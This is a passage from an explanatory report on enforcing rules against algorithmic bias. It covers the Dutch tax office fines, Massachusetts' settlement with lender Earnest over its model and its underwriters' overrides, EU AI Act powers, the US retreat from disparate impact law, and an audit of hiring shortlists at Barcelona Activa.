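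The tax office should have deleted its records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities in January 2014. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that the office still had such records for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018. The data protection authority published its findings in July 2020, six and a half years after the deletion date. It fined the office in December 2021, after the government had resigned over the scandal.

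The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax office did not need the nationality data to assess applications, fight organised fraud or sort applicants automatically by risk, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines. IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* quotes the authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, as saying that "unlawful processing with an algorithm has violated the right to non-discrimination". The authority's policy normally limits fines to €1 million per breach, but it set the policy aside because the case was so serious, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch tax authority handed record fine for discriminatory data processing*. The €2.75 million fine was a record for the authority.

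In April 2022 the authority fined the finance ministry another €3.7 million over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. This blacklist covered more people because it wasn't limited to benefits (DutchNews, 2022). An internal investigation had found that managers told staff to judge the risk of fraud partly by people's nationality and appearance (WTOP, *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list*, 2022). Gifts to mosques also counted as a warning sign. The tax office began developing the list in 2001 and stopped using it only in March 2020, when the public learned of it (DutchNews, 2025).

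Fining a ministry is a weak punishment because the money only moves from one part of the state to another. The authority's findings were more useful because they gave parents and members of parliament an official account of what the tax office had done with the data.

### Earnest's model and its underwriters

In July 2025 the lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle the state attorney general's claims about its student loans. The agreement, titled *Assurance of Discontinuance*, is unusual because it covers both Earnest's model and the people who overrode it. Earnest denies the allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

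Earnest's refinancing model gave each applicant a score that affected approval and the interest rate. Until September 2017, the score depended partly on the "cohort default rate", the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans, so two people with the same income and debts could get different scores because of where they had studied. The attorney general alleged that using this rate was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than White ones. Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically rejected applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card, before assessing whether they could repay.

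Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any departure from the model. But according to the attorney general, until 2018 underwriters could in practice override the model on both approval and price at their own discretion. For example, an underwriter might offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. Underwriters had a five-page list of factors to consider, but no guidance on how to weigh them and no established way to record why they made an exception. Some applicants with similar finances got different results.

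Earnest later designed a model, at least in part, to replicate decisions from its refinancing business. If underwriters had favoured some groups, the new model could have learned to do the same. An owner that doesn't record overrides may train its next model on them without knowing whether they are biased.

The lender's explanations to rejected applicants were also unreliable. Staff had to pick the reasons for a rejection from a menu, and some versions of the menu omitted educational factors that the model had used, so staff chose another reason. Applicants might then have tried to fix a problem that hadn't caused their rejection.

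The attorney general alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact or checked its underwriters' decisions for discrimination. The settlement requires it to:

- test its models and automatic rejection rules every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from staff
- keep each application's data, the model's prediction, how staff used that prediction, and the outcome
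- document underwriters' decisions, review them every year for discrimination, and control overrides
- appoint a team to oversee its algorithms, and let employees report suspected bias without reprisal
- stop using the cohort default rate, school rankings and the automatic green card rule
- send the attorney general a report on its first review, then yearly reports for three years, and provide raw data on Massachusetts customers on request

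The settlement came almost eight years after Earnest had dropped the default rate from its refinancing model. The agreement gives no figures for the size of any racial gap and doesn't guarantee borrowers compensation, although the attorney general may use the payment for that. The records may be more useful than the payment, because Earnest or the state can compare predictions, overrides and outcomes to find out whether a future gap comes from the model or the underwriters.

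### What the AI Act lets authorities demand

The AI Act will give European authorities many of the powers that Massachusetts used. Each country's market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act, can demand a high-risk system's documentation and the data used to train and test it. It can also demand the source code, but only if it needs the code to check compliance and other methods have failed. If the authority finds that a system endangers fundamental rights, it can order the developer to correct, withdraw or recall the system. It can require action on such a system even if the system meets all the Act's requirements.

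A developer that learns of a "serious incident" involving its high-risk system must report it to the authority, generally within 15 days. The definition includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination can count as one. The authority must then inform the public bodies that enforce those rights.

Incident reports work better for accidents than for bias, because bias such as an impact ratio of 0.70 shows up across many decisions rather than in a single event. A developer has to report only once it has established that its system caused the breach or probably did, so a developer that never compares results across groups will have no incident to report.

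Equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights can access the documents the Act requires companies to keep, if they need them for their work. If the documents aren't enough to tell whether a company has discriminated, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to have the system tested. These powers could help bodies like the ones that ruled against Facebook's job adverts but had no power to fine the company. They may be less useful for checking human reviewers' decisions, because the Act doesn't generally require owners to record why a reviewer accepted or overrode a recommendation.

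Companies that breach the duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). Each country decides whether to fine its own public bodies, so a scandal like the Dutch one might bring no fine under the Act.

Most of the Act's enforcement rules have applied since 2 August 2026, but the duties for hiring and credit tools were postponed to 2 December 2027. Until then, authorities have to rely mainly on data protection and discrimination law to deal with bias in these tools.

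### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In the United States, federal agencies have been giving up disparate impact, the legal theory under which statistical evidence of bias is most useful because it doesn't require proof of intent. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to avoid using it as far as possible. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close disparate impact complaints by the end of September. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to drop the theory from its lending rules, and in December the Justice Department repealed its rules against discriminatory effects in programmes that receive federal money.

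The president's order argues that disparate impact liability treats unequal results as presumed discrimination and so pushes employers to balance their workforces by race instead of hiring on merit. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion makes a similar constitutional argument.

Critics reply that the law doesn't require balanced results, since an employer can defend a practice that the job requires. They also point out that intent is very hard to prove and that a model has none. For example, Earnest allegedly used college default rates, a variable that a lender could choose without thinking about race.

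The government's worry hardly applies when a company chooses a better target or drops a bad input, because neither change treats people differently by race. Without disparate impact law, developers would have less reason to look for these fixes.

As of late 2026, rejected applicants can still bring disparate impact claims, as Mobley has against Workday, but they have to find lawyers, money and data with little federal help. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* describes the Earnest settlement as an example of states stepping in while federal enforcement shrinks.

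A narrower federal reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act could weaken state cases that rely on it. Massachusetts alleged that Earnest's use of default rates broke that act, but also that the practice was unfair under the state's own consumer law, which federal agencies can't rewrite. The attorney general had warned in 2024 that existing state laws apply to AI, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). People in states with weaker laws or less active attorneys general will have less protection.

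### Staff, skills and access

Regulators need people with the expertise to use their powers. New York City's consumer department could consult technical experts elsewhere in the city government but rarely did. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many regulators deal with some of the harms AI can cause, but none coordinates the work, and it wants a dedicated AI regulator. Such a regulator could bring scarce experts together, though they would still need to work with regulators who understand hiring, lending or policing.

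Independent auditors can supply skills that a regulator lacks, but they depend on companies for access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York's rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Gerchick and colleagues found that the audits they read did not usually report how much access the auditor had. Gerchick and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any test they like through a remote connection, so that the developer doesn't have to hand over the model.

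The employer or supplier usually also chooses and pays the auditor. New York bars auditors from having a financial interest in the companies they audit, but an auditor known for unfavorable findings may still lose business. One auditor in Gerchick's collection gave tools "pass" marks on various standards even when most applicants' demographic data were missing, and the researchers found no published case of it failing a tool.

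### Auditing the people as well as the tool

An audit of the software alone can miss bias in how people use it. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined the whole hiring process at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. Its analysts turn an employer's vacancy into search terms, look for candidates on the commercial platform TalentClue, and choose a shortlist by hand. The data cover about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies between 2017 and 2022.

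Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that chance could explain. An auditor who checked only the overall result would have found nothing wrong, but Galdón-Clavell saw a different pattern in the shortlists after separating them by type of job.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
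| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Paying €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Paying over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |

Women did as well as men in part-time jobs and in jobs paying under €15,000, but worse in full-time and better-paid ones. The data don't include candidates' skills or experience, so some of the gap may reflect differences in qualifications.

The audit also couldn't establish whether the software or the analysts caused the gap. TalentClue's maker didn't disclose how the platform matches and ranks candidates, even to the agency. The agency hadn't recorded which search terms its analysts used, whether they filtered candidates by age or sex (which the platform allows), or why they left people off a shortlist. A regulator with the power to demand documents could have obtained the matching rules, but not records that nobody had kept.

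The results also depended on the year. The gap in shortlisting rates between men and women fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Shortlisting rates for everyone roughly halved over the same period, which alone would have cut the gap to a little over three points, so something else also narrowed it. Galdón-Clavell, who runs an auditing firm, argues for continuous monitoring in addition to periodic audits. Her firm could profit from that, but the figures support her, because an audit of 2022 alone would have missed most of the problem.

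Regulators could extend an audit like New York's to reviewers without much extra work for employers. The auditor would calculate separate impact ratios for the tool's recommendations and the reviewers' final decisions, and report how often reviewers overrode the tool for each group. In the earlier example, where recruiters rescued far more people in group A than in group B, the override rates would show a preference that the two ratios don't. The law would also have to cover every tool whose output reviewers see, so that an employer couldn't avoid the audit by saying that its reviewers make the final decisions.
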